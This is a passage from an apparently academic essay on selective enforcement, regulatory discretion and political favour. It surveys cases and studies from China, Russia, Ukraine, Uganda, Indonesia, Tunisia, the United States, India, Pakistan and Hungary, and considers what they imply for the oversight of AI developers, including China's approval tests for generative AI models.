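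Tapscott considers it extremely difficult to establish whether the confusion is deliberate, and she did not try to prove a master plan. But she argues that President Yoweri Museveni's government has repeatedly made choices that increased unpredictability, such as splitting up institutions and raising citizen militias.

Her interviewees were mostly poor young men involved in local security. Unlike them, a company can hire lawyers or move its business abroad. Her account is also hard to apply to favours. Unpredictability can make people cautious and keep them from organising, but they have little reason to offer anything for lenient treatment if they can't tell what earns it or whom to please.

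Russia seems to have combined the two. In *A Game with Unknown Rules*, Trudolyubov (2018) argues that prosecutions such as those of the theatre director Kirill Serebrennikov and the former economics minister Alexei Ulyukayev impress the country's elites and shape their strategies, although nobody can interpret these cases with confidence. People know who is dangerous to offend but not exactly what gives offence.

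### China's warnings and its technology crackdown

Much of the deterrence can come from stories about such cases. *Amplifying Silence* (Stern and Hassid, 2012), a study of Chinese lawyers and journalists, calls them "control parables". Someone gets into trouble, colleagues speculate about the reason, and the story becomes advice about what not to do. Some of these stories encourage people to take a risk, but many encourage them to pull back. Since nobody knows the real reason for the punishment, a cautious listener may avoid far more than officials meant to forbid.

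People can also see enforcement as more arbitrary than it is. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression* reports that censors were no more likely to remove internet posts that attacked the state and its leaders than posts that did not. They targeted collective expression, a pattern that earlier observers had missed. Interviews are therefore good evidence of the beliefs about enforcement that guide people's behaviour, but weaker evidence of how officials choose their targets.

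The best-known Chinese case involving companies began in October 2020, when Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, publicly criticised the country's financial regulators. Ten days later the authorities halted the share offering of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for making merchants sell only on its platform, a practice the authorities had tolerated for years. That September Alibaba promised 100 billion yuan for President Xi Jinping's "common prosperity" campaign.

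The sequence looks like retaliation for Ma's speech followed by a donation to regain favour, but parts of it have other possible explanations. Regulators had serious concerns about the risks in Ant's lending. They also fined the delivery company Meituan and investigated the taxi firm Didi, neither of which had made a speech like Ma's. The pressure eased for much of the industry in 2022, when the economy was slowing. The case shows that political direction could lead to sudden enforcement of a dormant law. It is much weaker evidence that Alibaba's donation bought the company leniency.

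In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Zhang attributes China's swings between lax and harsh enforcement to how authority is organised there. While the leadership wants growth, agencies have little reason to confront successful firms. Once the leadership signals displeasure, agencies compete to show they are acting, and go too far. The damage then leads the leadership to call for restraint. On this account, a firm's risk depends heavily on the leadership's current attitude, and favours to a single agency offer limited protection.

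### China's approval of AI models

China's rules for generative AI combine vague duties with a requirement for official permission. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services with six other agencies in July 2023. The measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that damages the national image or undermines social stability. None of these phrases has a fixed meaning. A service offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. In practice, the provider waits for the regulator to accept the filing before it launches the service. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services.

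In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee turned some of these duties into tests. In a technical document, TC260-003, it listed 31 risks, eight of them under the heading of socialist values, and told providers to build banks of test questions.

| What the provider tests | Minimum size | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 questions in the bank, 1,000 in the sample | 90 percent acceptable |
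| Questions that the model should refuse | 500 in the bank | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions that the model should answer | 500 in the bank | At most 5 percent refused |
| Training data checked by hand | 4,000 items | 96 percent acceptable |

The limit on refusals prevents a developer from passing with a model that declines to discuss anything related to China. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, follows the same approach.

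These numbers reduce some of the uncertainty, because a developer knows how many questions to prepare and roughly how well its model must do. In the worked example, this lowers m, the cost of gaining legal protection through safety work, so money is better spent on compliance than on favour. An official would also find it awkward to reject a model for refusing too little if it had refused 99 percent of the forbidden questions.

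The measures still leave much room for discretion. The score depends on someone's judgment of whether each answer offends socialist values, and the regulator is not obliged to accept a model that passes. Passing also does not put a provider in full compliance. A model that scores 90 percent has given 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000, and the measures contain no exemption for those answers. Officials could then use the provider's own assessment as a record of its breaches, much like Kuchma's files.

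The standard therefore probably limits the discretion of the staff who handle routine filings more than that of senior officials. It would work as a safe harbour only if a passing score guaranteed acceptance and protected the provider afterwards. According to Ledeneva, new formal rules in Russia often became one more constraint that people managed informally. That need not happen in China, and the hundreds of accepted services suggest that many applicants go through a fairly routine process. But a list of accepted services leaves out the companies that gave up or are still waiting. None of this is evidence that Chinese officials trade approvals for favours.

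### Weak courts and many levers

In each of these countries, a person targeted by the government has little hope of protection from the courts. Ledeneva reports that Russian regional governors dominated the courts and prosecutors in their territory. In Ukraine under President Viktor Yanukovych, the head of the Supreme Court did not seek another term in 2011. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *The "Blackmail State" Re-Emerges in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian experts claimed he stood aside in a deal that ended a criminal case involving his family. If they were right, officials used selective enforcement to remove a judge who might have restrained it. In China, the Communist Party leads both the courts and the regulators.

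Judges in weak courts do not always obey the government. Uganda's Supreme Court voted only four to three to uphold the removal of the presidential age limit, and Russian judges threw out some of the cases that Bækken studied. Some chance of success may even help the government, as it did with the brother in Gulu, by keeping people in a procedure that the government controls.

In each of these states, one person or group also directs many agencies. Kuchma could use the tax ministry, the interior ministry and the secret police against the same farm director. Satisfying one inspector therefore does not make a firm safer, because the ruler can send another. If a judge blocks one case, other agencies can still act. The uncoordinated agencies in Shleifer and Vishny's model, by contrast, each demand their own payment. A single ruler can make a more reliable bargain with a firm, and can also ask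 for things that no tax inspector would want, such as silence about a policy.

These similarities do not prove that weak courts or concentrated power cause the practice. Scholars chose the countries because selective enforcement was already conspicuous there, and nobody can know how Kuchma's election would have gone without the files. Scholars write less about states with vague laws and honest officials. Statistics on firms in Indonesia, Tunisia and China come closer to measuring what connections are worth. All four countries also have both weak courts and concentrated power, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The United States partly separates them, because its courts often rule against the government but its president can direct many agencies at once.

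## Statistics and surveys on political connections and enforcement

Economists usually look for favour by comparing politically connected firms with unconnected ones. A connection may be a family tie, a former mayor among the executives or a record of donations to politicians. If connected firms face fewer inspections or smaller fines than similar unconnected firms, favour is one possible explanation. But firms that seek connections are often larger or more exposed to regulation to begin with, so it is hard to find similar firms to compare them with.

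### What connections were worth in Indonesia and Tunisia

Rumours about the health of Indonesia's President Suharto reached the Jakarta stock exchange six times between 1995 and 1997. In *Estimating the Value of Political Connections*, Fisman (2001) compared how the share prices of 79 firms reacted. A Jakarta consultancy had rated the business groups that owned these firms from 1 to 5 by how much their profits depended on political connections, and it gave the companies of Suharto's children a 5.

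In all six episodes, the more dependent firms lost more on average, and the gap was wider when the rumour was more serious. For each further 1 percent that the market fell, a firm lost about another 0.28 percent for each extra point on the scale. Investment bankers told Fisman that the market would probably fall by 20 percent if Suharto died suddenly. At that rate, a firm would lose about 5.8 percent more for each extra point, and the most dependent firms, which scored four points higher than the least dependent, would lose 23 percentage points more.

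Fisman warns that this last figure lies far outside the range of his data, because none of the rumours was nearly that serious. He also checked whether dependent firms simply react more strongly to bad news, and found no such pattern after Indonesia floated its currency in August 1997. His argument fits less well with early 1998, when Suharto's government was collapsing but dependence did not predict share returns. Fisman attributes this to the devaluation, riots and thin trading of those months. *Does Democratization Promote Competition?*, a later World Bank working paper, supports his reading. It found that connected manufacturers lost substantial market share after Suharto resigned.

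Share prices reflect every benefit of a connection, including cheap loans and government contracts, and lenient enforcement may have been a small part of the total. The Tunisian evidence is more closely linked to regulation. After President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled in 2011, the state confiscated his family's firms, so researchers knew which firms were connected. According to the World Bank's *All in the Family, State Capture in Tunisia* (2014), 220 of these firms provided less than 1 percent of jobs but took 21 percent of all private-sector profits in 2010.

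In *All in the family*, Rijkers, Freund and Nucifora (2017) found that the family's firms had an especially large share of output and profits in sectors where businesses needed official authorisation or where the law restricted foreign investment. This is consistent with control over permission being the easiest power to abuse, but the researchers attribute part of the pattern to the relatives' choice of the most profitable sectors. A telephone network, for instance, can earn large profits with few workers under any government. The researchers accept that causality is difficult to establish.

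A book chapter on the same firms, *State Capture in Ben Ali's Tunisia*, reports that they were also more likely to evade tariffs and other taxes, which is closer to lenient enforcement. But the firms' owners were the president's relatives, so the Tunisian figures do not show what a company without family ties would have gained from a donation or a compliment.

### Worker deaths in China

The closest match to AI safety oversight is a study of workplace safety. Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, collected data on 276 listed Chinese companies in mining, chemicals, metals, oil and construction from 2008 to 2013. They counted a company as connected if one of its top executives had been an official with the rank of vice-mayor or higher. Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 workers, compared with 0.024 at the others.

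Connected companies were also larger, and the state owned more of their shares. After adjusting for such differences, Fisman and Wang still estimated a death rate about three times as high at connected companies. They then looked only at companies that gained or lost a connected executive during the period, to compare each company with itself. The death rate at these companies was more than twice as high while a connected executive was in post.

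The evidence that inspectors were lenient is weaker. Companies did not have to disclose safety violations, so Fisman and Wang searched newspapers for reports of them. Among the companies that switched, in years without deaths, they found reports of a major violation in 4.6 percent of cases without a connected executive and in none with one. So few violations were reported that chance alone would produce a gap like this about one time in nine. A well-connected company may also find it easier to keep a bad inspection out of the newspapers. But pollution fines also suggest leniency. The same companies were fined in 7.1 percent of the years when they had a connected executive and in 17 percent of the years when they did not.

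This protection seems to have ended when workers died. In years with a fatal accident, newspapers reported violations at about 16 percent of both connected and unconnected companies. Over the 30 trading days after an accident, the shares of connected companies fell over 8 percent further than those of unconnected ones. The connected executives often left, but 19 of the 26 departures that followed a fatal accident led to another high-level post, so the executives who had provided the protection lost little.

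In the worked example, favour cuts the risk of punishment by the same proportion whatever harm the breach has caused. The Chinese data suggest that favour reduces this risk mainly when no harm has yet occurred. This matters for AI because many safety duties, such as testing a model before release, are meant to apply before any harm occurs.

Fisman and Wang explain the pattern with a model of the inspector's career. Auditing a firm costs the inspector a, and a fatal accident there would do damage D to the inspector's prospects. A firm that skimps on safety has a probability q of a fatal accident in each of two periods, unless a first accident forces it to comply. The inspector then never audits the firm if

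a ≥ q × (2 − q) × D

With invented figures of 10 percent for q and 100 for D, the right-hand side is 19. An ordinary firm that costs 10 to audit is then worth auditing, but a connected firm might cost 25 because its friends can make trouble, so the inspector leaves it alone. If D rises to 150, the right-hand side becomes 28.5 and the connected firm is worth auditing too.

From 2005, many Chinese provinces adopted "no safety, no promotion" policies, which denied promotion to officials who missed their safety targets. In provinces that did so during the study period, the death rate fell by 86 percent at politically connected companies and by 30 percent at the others. Deaths were falling nationally anyway, and provinces that depended on coal were more likely to adopt the policy, so Fisman and Wang call the result suggestive.

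Their model also predicted that connected executives would lose their value once inspectors had reason to act, but companies kept hiring them, and connected companies stayed more profitable. Connected companies in these provinces also began to receive fewer pollution fines than their rivals, perhaps because they had turned their influence on another regulator. If so, stricter incentives at one agency may shift some favour-seeking to another.

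The main threat to the study is that companies may hire former officials because they expect accidents. Fisman and Wang reply that investors would then react less to an accident at a connected company, but the shares of connected companies fell further. This is a good answer, though some other difference between companies that hire former officials and companies that don't could still explain the result.

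### Accounting and banking in the United States

Political connections predict leniency even in the United States, where firms can challenge a penalty before independent judges and their donations to politicians are mostly lawful and public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices the accounts of listed companies. Correia (2014), in *Political connections and SEC enforcement*, found that firms with a long record of lobbying and political donations were less likely to face SEC enforcement, and paid lower penalties if the SEC did prosecute. Donations to politicians with power over the SEC had more effect than other donations. The International Business Times reports that Correia examined more than 7,300 corrections of financial statements from 1996 to 2006, and that firms that increased their donations by $1 million over five years halved their probability of prosecution.

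*Negation of Sanctions* found a similar pattern for individuals. Executives who had committed fraud received lighter civil and criminal sanctions if they had made political contributions, and more of the penalty fell on their firms.

The strongest challenge to Correia comes from the SEC's regular reviews of company accounts, an earlier stage of its work in which staff send comment letters asking a firm to explain or correct something. *Is the SEC captured?* (Heese, Khan and Ramanna, 2017) used letters from 2005 to 2012 to compare firms that made political donations with closely matched firms that did not. Donors had a 38.5 percent chance of receiving a letter, compared with 33.7 percent for the other firms. Reviews of politically active firms also covered more topics, took longer and involved more senior staff.

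Heese and colleagues think that the staff probably treat political activity as a warning sign. The firms then correct their accounts early, which would leave the enforcement division less to punish. This could account for part of Correia's result, but it explains less well why connected firms pay lower penalties once the SEC has prosecuted them. The two stages also differ in that politically appointed commissioners vote on enforcement, while career staff send the letters. Heese and colleagues doubt that this difference is the full explanation, since it would explain why connected firms receive equal treatment at the letter stage, but not stricter treatment.

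Firms behave as if influence were worth having. Steel's *Lobbying Against Enforcement* uses nearly two decades of SEC investigation records, obtained partly through a freedom of information request. When the SEC opened an investigation, politically active firms increased their lobbying by about 32 percent and moved their donations towards incumbents, party leaders and committee leaders. This is one of the better tests of the favour claim, because it follows the same firms as their exposure changes. It shows that firms hoped for favours from officials but does not measure whether they received any.

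Steel's finding also affects how to read the other studies. If trouble with the regulator leads firms to lobby, firms that lobby should look more heavily penalised than other firms, even if lobbying helps them. Studies that find lobbying firms are penalised less may therefore understate the benefit of lobbying.

*Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (Lambert, 2019) found that regulators were 44.7 percent less likely to act against banks that lobbied. This could be because good banks lobby to show regulators that they are sound, or because banks lobby to get lenient treatment. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Lambert reports that lobbying banks had a 12 percent higher risk of default and earned almost 50 percent less on their assets. He therefore favours the second explanation, though he does not exclude the first.

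Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel (2019), in *Lobbying, Regulatory Enforcement and Corporate Governance*, disagree with Lambert. Among the 173 large bank holding companies they studied, lobbying was associated with fewer enforcement actions against the subsidiaries of well-governed companies but more against those of badly governed ones. If regulators simply rewarded lobbying, both groups would have faced fewer actions. Lambert's data cover many more banks, including small ones, so both results could be right for the banks they describe.

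A general fall in enforcement against banks is much weaker evidence of favour, because softer policy towards every bank would produce the same fall. According to Banking Dive, a review by Brookings Institution researchers found that enforcement actions by all three main federal bank regulators declined between 2015 and 2025, under presidents of both parties.

### Pollution penalties and tariff exemptions

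The best-designed of these studies, Heitz, Wang and Wang's *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement* (2021), uses races for Congress between 1980 and 2010 that were won by less than five percentage points. Chance plays a large part in such close results, so firms that backed the winners should resemble firms that backed the losers, except that the first group now has a connection to someone in office.

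The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) investigated both groups equally often under the Clean Air Act. Monitors near their plants showed no clear difference in pollution, apart from weak evidence that the connected firms emitted more carbon monoxide. Yet the connected firms received fewer penalties and smaller fines. A firm's total fines fell by about 4.4 percent when the share of its candidates who won their close races rose by about 32 percentage points (one standard deviation, a measure of how much firms typically differ).

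Two further results make favour a more likely explanation. The benefit was greater for firms whose candidates sat on committees with power over the EPA, and penalties rose again when a firm's politician lost office. However, the estimate for total fines is only just statistically significant by the usual test. Most firms also paid no fine in a typical year, which makes a percentage change in fines hard to interpret.

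In this study, as in Correia's, connections helped when officials decided on punishment. In China they seem to have helped earlier, by keeping inspectors away. An agency that publishes only the number of its inspections could therefore look impartial while treating firms very differently afterwards.

Tariff exemptions, like licences, require an official's permission. From 2018 the United States imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, and companies could ask the US Trade Representative to exempt particular products. Officials applied three criteria that left them considerable discretion: whether the product was available outside China, whether the tariff would cause severe economic harm and whether the product mattered to Chinese industrial plans.

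*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, by Fotak, Lee, Megginson and Salas, examined about 7,000 exemption applications from listed companies. Officials granted about 15 percent of them. Companies that donated one standard deviation more to Republicans, who then held the presidency, were about 4 percentage points more likely to receive an exemption, while those that donated one standard deviation more to Democrats were about 3 points less likely.

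Companies chose whom to support, so donors to the two parties may have differed in what they imported and how strong their applications were. But the opposite signs are hard to explain by skill alone, because a company with good lawyers and a large Washington office should have done well whichever party it supported.

### How large the effects are

The studies measure different things, so their results can only be put side by side roughly, as proportions.

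| Study | Connection | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisman and Wang (China) | Former senior official among the executives | Years with a pollution fine | 58 percent fewer |
| Correia (US) | $1 million more in donations over five years | Probability of prosecution | About 50 percent lower |
| Lambert (US) | Any lobbying | Probability of enforcement action | 44.7 percent lower |
| Fotak and colleagues (US) | One standard deviation more in donations to Republicans | Probability of a tariff exemption | Roughly 25 percent higher |
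| Heitz and colleagues (US) | One standard deviation more winning candidates | Total fines | 4.4 percent lower |

The Chinese figure is not much larger than the first two American ones. It comes only from companies that gained or lost a connected executive. The full sample, in which unconnected companies were much smaller, showed no such gap. The study closest to random assignment has by far the smallest effect, which suggests that some of the larger effects reflect the kind of firm that seeks connections. But Heitz and colleagues measure only the effect of a few extra connections in Congress. Firms that backed the losers in close races usually had other connections there, so the full effect of being connected is probably larger than 4.4 percent.

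Share prices allow a more direct comparison between the two kinds of country. Fisman describes work by the political scientist Brian Roberts on the unexpected death of the American senator Henry Jackson. Shares in companies tied to Jackson fell and shares in companies tied to his successor on the Armed Services Committee rose, but both effects were small. One senator controls far less than Suharto did, which is relevant to the comparison because a firm in a country with many centres of power has less to gain from any one political connection.

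Correia's figure also gives a first, very rough value for k, which measures how expensive leniency is. If $1 million halved the risk of prosecution, k would be about $1.4 million, rather than the $10 million assumed in the worked example, and the firm in that example would spend about $6 million on favour. Real firms cannot easily do this through donations, because a company's political committee can legally give a candidate only $10,000 in an election cycle. Even $1 million means at least 100 donations of the maximum size. Firms able to give that much are also unusual in other ways, so the figure is better evidence that leniency can be cheap compared with the penalties at stake than of its actual price.

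### What firms report about waiting times

Researchers can use surveys to detect unequal treatment without having to decide which firms are connected. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015), in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, compared two World Bank datasets on construction permits, operating licences and imports. In *Doing Business*, local experts estimated how long a procedure would take a firm that followed the law. In the Enterprise Surveys, managers reported how long it had actually taken them.

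The official times were a poor guide to what firms experienced. Many firms finished far sooner than the law seemed to allow, while others in the same country waited for months. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett found in an earlier paper on Africa, written with Gita Khun-Jush, that firms within one country differed more from each other than country averages did. The gap between the official and actual process also grew as formal requirements became heavier. They concluded that firms in such places face "deals" instead of rules, and that these deals depend on who the firm is and what it does for the official.

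Suppose a construction permit officially takes 200 days. One firm gets its permit in 15 days and another waits for 250. If the legislature cuts the official time to 100 days, the first firm gains nothing, and the second gains only if officials start to follow the law. The written requirement still matters to both, because it determines what happens to a firm without a deal. Heavier requirements make a deal more valuable, much as a larger v or S does in the worked example.

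Reported waiting times can differ for honest reasons. A warehouse needs fewer checks than a chemical plant, some applicants send in incomplete forms, and managers misremember dates. The surveys also miss firms that gave up before they applied. A quick permit may also come from a bribe that any firm could pay, in which case connections matter little. Pritchett calls such arrangements open deals, and calls those that only favoured firms can get closed deals. The problem for AI oversight would mostly be closed deals.

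The same method would suit export licences for AI chips or the review of new models. A researcher could compare the official processing time with the time each company waited, then check whether the quick approvals went to companies on good terms with the government. General questions about legal uncertainty would be less useful, since firms dislike unclear rules even when officials are honest. It would also be hard to promise frontier developers anonymity, because there are so few that officials could often guess who had complained.

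### The part that vague wording plays

Most of these studies compare politically connected firms with unconnected firms under the same law. They can therefore show that connections are associated with leniency, but not whether a more clearly worded law would reduce that leniency.

The American pollution study suggests that clear wording is not enough to prevent political favour. The EPA publishes exact limits for the main pollutants, but it has discretion over enforcement, and fines still varied with whether the candidates a firm had supported won. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court accepted that an agency must weigh its resources and its chances of success before it acts on a violation, which leaves it free to let many violations pass. Heitz and colleagues propose that the law should state more explicitly which violations lead to enforcement. Their results make this a sensible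 proposal, but they did not observe a case in which Congress tried it.

Open-ended wording does not always help well-connected firms. The statute behind the SEC's comment letters lists several reasons to review a company and then adds "any other factors that the Commission may consider relevant". This gives SEC staff almost complete freedom to decide which companies to review, yet they scrutinized politically active firms more than others.

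The Tunisian and tariff studies fit the favour claim better, because connected firms did well where officials had to give permission. But Tunisia's licensed sectors differed from its other sectors in many ways besides licensing, and the tariff study has no comparison group of applications that officials judged by precise criteria. To separate the effect of discretion from the effect of connections, a study would need a case where officials' discretion changed while the firms and the officials stayed the same.

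## Experiments and natural experiments on officials' discretion

Several studies come close to this. Some are experiments, in which a government let researchers decide at random where officials would have more or less freedom. Others are natural experiments, in which a new law changed officials' freedom and researchers compared outcomes before and after the change, or on either side of a threshold.

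### Pollution inspections in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has strict pollution limits but too few inspectors to enforce them. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary of the experiment's design, explains that the regulator therefore used a lot of discretion in deciding which plants to inspect and punish. In the year before the experiment, about 40 percent of the plants in the sample were inspected less often than the rules required.

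Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the regulator on 960 high-polluting plants. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen half and assigned the extra visits by lottery. Each of these plants was certain of a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter. Among the other plants, the regulator still chose which to inspect. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which group an inspection report came from, and Duflo and colleagues found no sign that they treated the groups differently.

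Doubling the inspections improved compliance only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. To separate the effect of extra visits from the effect of choosing plants at random, Duflo and colleagues built a model of a regulator that has a rough idea of each plant's pollution and inspects where it expects to reduce pollution most. They estimated that under the regulator's targeting, half the plants would receive less than one inspection a year, while the dirtiest might receive ten. The regulator's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

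That last figure comes from a simulation that assumes the regulator wants to reduce pollution. A regulator can also target well on average and still protect its friends. Suppose that 10 of 100 plants are very dirty and the regulator can make eight inspections. It inspects eight of the very dirty plants and skips the other two, which belong to friends. Eight random inspections would find 0.8 very dirty plants on average, so discretion looks ten times as effective as a lottery, even though favour fully protected two of the worst polluters.

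The regulator could also have targeted plants better with more information. Inspectors had taken pollution readings at only about 40 percent of the plants in the previous year, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

Officials also had a choice after inspection, and at each later step in a case they took no further action about 83 percent of the time. They were about 15 percentage points less likely to drop a case after a reading more than five times the legal limit, so punishment depended partly on how much a plant polluted. But they took no further action against most of these plants, so they had plenty of room to favour some of them if they wanted to.

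### Buyers and auditors in Punjab

In Punjab, Pakistan, each government office has a procurement officer who buys its supplies. An auditor from the Accountant General's office must approve most payments in advance and can demand more paperwork first. When researchers asked officers why the government got poor value for money, unclear audit requirements were among the three most important reasons. The survey's description of this reason also said that auditors did not clear bills without "inside connections or payment of speed money". This is an exchange of compliance for favour between two parts of the same government.

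Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, randomly assigned about 600 officers in 26 districts to four groups. One group received more autonomy. Its officers could spend about $1,000 in cash without advance approval, and the finance department sent out a checklist of the only documents an auditor could require for other purchases. A second group could earn bonuses of up to two months' salary for good value, a third received both changes, and the fourth carried on as before. The researchers compared prices across more than 21,000 purchases of 25 simple goods, such as paper and pens. Prices varied widely, with offices paying between 3.5 and 115 rupees for pens worth 25, according to *Autonomy* (2020), VoxDev's summary of the experiment.

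Autonomy reduced prices by about 9 percent without reducing quality. Bonuses alone reduced them by about 3 percent, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Bandiera and colleagues also measured how obstructive each district's auditor was by the share of purchases the auditor approved in the last month of the financial year, just before unspent budgets lapsed. Autonomy had no effect on prices where auditors were prompt, but it reduced them by up to 20 percent where auditors delayed. The researchers had not planned this comparison before the experiment, so it is weaker evidence than the average effect.

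The checklist gave officers more discretion by taking some from auditors, whose open-ended power to demand documents it replaced with a closed list. VoxDev presents the result as a case for autonomy over rules, but the checklist was itself a rule. Officers received the cash and the checklist together, so nobody can tell which had the larger effect.

Bandiera and colleagues illustrate their argument with a model in which the lowest possible price is 100:

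| | Good auditor | Bad auditor | No advance audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good officer | 100 | 135 | 100 |
| Bad officer | 113 | 138 | 123 |

A "bad" official may be corrupt or lazy. If half the officers and half the auditors are bad, the average price is 121.5 with an advance audit and 111.5 without one. If half the officers are bad, the audit lowers the average price only when fewer than one in six auditors is bad. Supervision therefore helps only if supervisors are much more reliable than the people they supervise, because a bad supervisor also makes good officials perform worse.

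### Water-quality penalties in California

*Understanding Disparities in Punishment* (Kang and Silveira, 2021) studies California's nine regional water boards, which can impose different penalties for similar violations. Kang and Silveira used structural estimation, fitting a model of regulators' and polluters' decisions to data on 15,827 violations at 228 wastewater plants from 2000 to 2014. They then used the model to calculate what would happen under rules that nobody had tried.

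One plant might pay a larger penalty than another for the same violation because its discharge does more harm, because it responds differently to penalties, or because its regulator is stricter. Kang and Silveira separated these explanations by looking at how plants reacted when California tightened enforcement in the mid-2000s. They calculated that differences in the severity of penalties would shrink by only 11 percent if every regulator had the same view of how harmful violations are and how costly they are to punish. Most of the variation came from differences in what compliance cost the plants.

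They also tested two simpler systems. If regulators had to charge a fixed amount per violation, they would need to impose 10 percent more in penalties to achieve the same compliance. If every plant faced the same schedule of penalties, the plants whose violations regulators considered most harmful would commit more violations. But total violations would fall by about 6 percent under either system, and total penalties would rise. The case for discretion therefore depends partly on how much it costs to impose penalties, and someone who cared only about the number of violations might choose one of the simpler systems.

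The 11 percent figure also measures only differences between regulators. If all of them were too lenient, giving them identical preferences would not change that. Kang and Silveira imagined a regulator who valued clean water highly and faced almost no burden in punishing violators. Violations would fall by half under this regulator, and penalties would rise by 77 percent. They treat that fall as an upper limit on the violations that corruption or lack of dedication might explain, because some leniency may be justified.

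Penalties also tended to be higher in richer counties, which Kang and Silveira take as a sign that regulators respond to what residents want. Regulators may instead be neglecting poorer places. Washington State University's *EPA criminal sanctions align with area’s wealth, not pollution* (2026) describes a study that mapped 732 federal environmental prosecutions across the country and found them more likely in wealthy and educated counties. These are correlations between places, so they do not show that any company bought leniency.

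### Public contracts in Hungary

A Hungarian reform let public bodies avoid open auctions for contracts below a set value. State institutions could instead invite suppliers of their choice, according to *Below the radar* by the Hungarian news outlet Atlatszo. By Atlatszo's count, well-informed suppliers had earned almost 6 billion forints (about €20 million) since 2011 from contracts just under the limit.

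Szucs (2024), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, found a sudden change in the number of contracts at the threshold, which indicates that officials adjusted contract values to avoid auctions. This is useful evidence about what officials wanted, but it complicates the comparison, because contracts just below the threshold may differ from those just above it if officials chose which side to put them on. Szucs therefore also used the timing of the reform and a structural model. Greater discretion raised prices, led officials to choose less productive contractors and benefited firms with connections.

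The Czech Republic changed similar thresholds in 2012 and 2016. *Discretion and political favoritism* (Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus, 2025) used both changes to study construction contracts and suppliers' political ties, so the Hungarian reform is not the only such test.

### Limits on inspections in Russia

Between 2001 and 2004, new national laws in Russia limited business inspections, reduced the number of activities that needed a licence and made it easier to register a company. The laws applied in every region but relied on regional and local officials to carry them out. Yakovlev and Zhuravskaya used a survey of about 2,000 small and medium-sized firms to see what changed.

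*The Unequal Enforcement of Liberalization* (Yakovlev and Zhuravskaya, 2013) found that officials followed the new laws more closely in regions with a more transparent government, a better-informed population, more concentrated industry and greater control over their own budgets. Small firms did substantially better in the regions with stronger institutions. Elsewhere the reform had no effect or a negative one. The regions also differed in other ways, so the study cannot establish exactly which institution mattered, but it does show that officials can selectively enforce even a law meant to prevent selective enforcement.

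The result on concentrated industry is the most interesting for AI. An earlier version of the study, Yakovlev and Zhuravskaya's *Deregulation of Business* (2007), attributes better enforcement partly to powerful industrial lobbies. A few large firms can share the cost of watching officials more easily than thousands of small ones can. Frontier developers might therefore be able to defend a clear statute once they had one, but they might equally use their lobbying power to weaken it.

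*Deregulation of Business*, in its later discussion-paper version, found that the reform increased the number of new firms and small-business jobs but had no effect on pollution, which fewer inspections could have increased. This need not conflict with the Gujarat result, because the Russian reform covered small businesses generally, while the Indian experiment covered heavy polluters.

### Ambiguity in the laboratory

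Vagueness might still make people more careful. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison in which inmates could never tell whether they were being watched, and expected them to behave as if they always were. Calford and DeAngelo, in *Ambiguity and enforcement* (2023), tested this idea with a model and a laboratory experiment in which the enforcer could reveal or hide how it had divided its monitoring resources.

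In the model, secrecy reduces offences if potential offenders dislike uncertainty and increases them if they are drawn to it. Suppose breaking a rule earns $10 and the penalty is $40. If everyone knows that the chance of punishment is 20 percent, the expected penalty is $8 and the offence is profitable. If people know only that the chance is between 0 and 40 percent, someone who dislikes uncertainty may act as if it were 30 percent and obey, while someone drawn to uncertainty may act as if it were 10 percent and offend more confidently. In their experiment, Calford and DeAngelo found that enforcers behaved nearly optimally given the offenders' attitudes, so ambiguity had no general advantage.

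Hiding the level of enforcement is different from leaving the rule unclear. In paid experiments with 3,226 American online workers, some participants who could not be sure whether a rule applied used the doubt as an excuse to break it (Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema, 2023, *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*). Almendares and Gilbert (2025), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, argue that a vague standard can increase compliance by obscuring how much capacity the state has to enforce it. Their argument is theoretical, and the effect would be weaker for an AI company that meets its regulator every month.

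These designs do not test the claim about favour, because they concern the choice between obeying a rule and breaking it. A firm that dislikes uncertainty may also pay more for an official's goodwill, so the same ambiguity that makes participants obey in a laboratory could make firms spend more on favour. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by letting participants give money to the enforcer and comparing how much they give under an exact rule and a vague one.

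### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they compare discretion with different alternatives and leave different checks in place.

| Study | Alternative to discretion | Checks on officials | Result of more discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duflo and colleagues | Random inspections | Written record of regulatory actions | More pollution reduced per inspection |
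| Bandiera and colleagues | Advance audit with open-ended demands | Later audit and an online record of prices | Lower prices |
| Kang and Silveira | Uniform or fixed penalties | Published method, public comment and a hearing | Lower penalties for the same compliance |
| Szucs | Open auction | Little outside competition | Higher prices and more business for connected firms |

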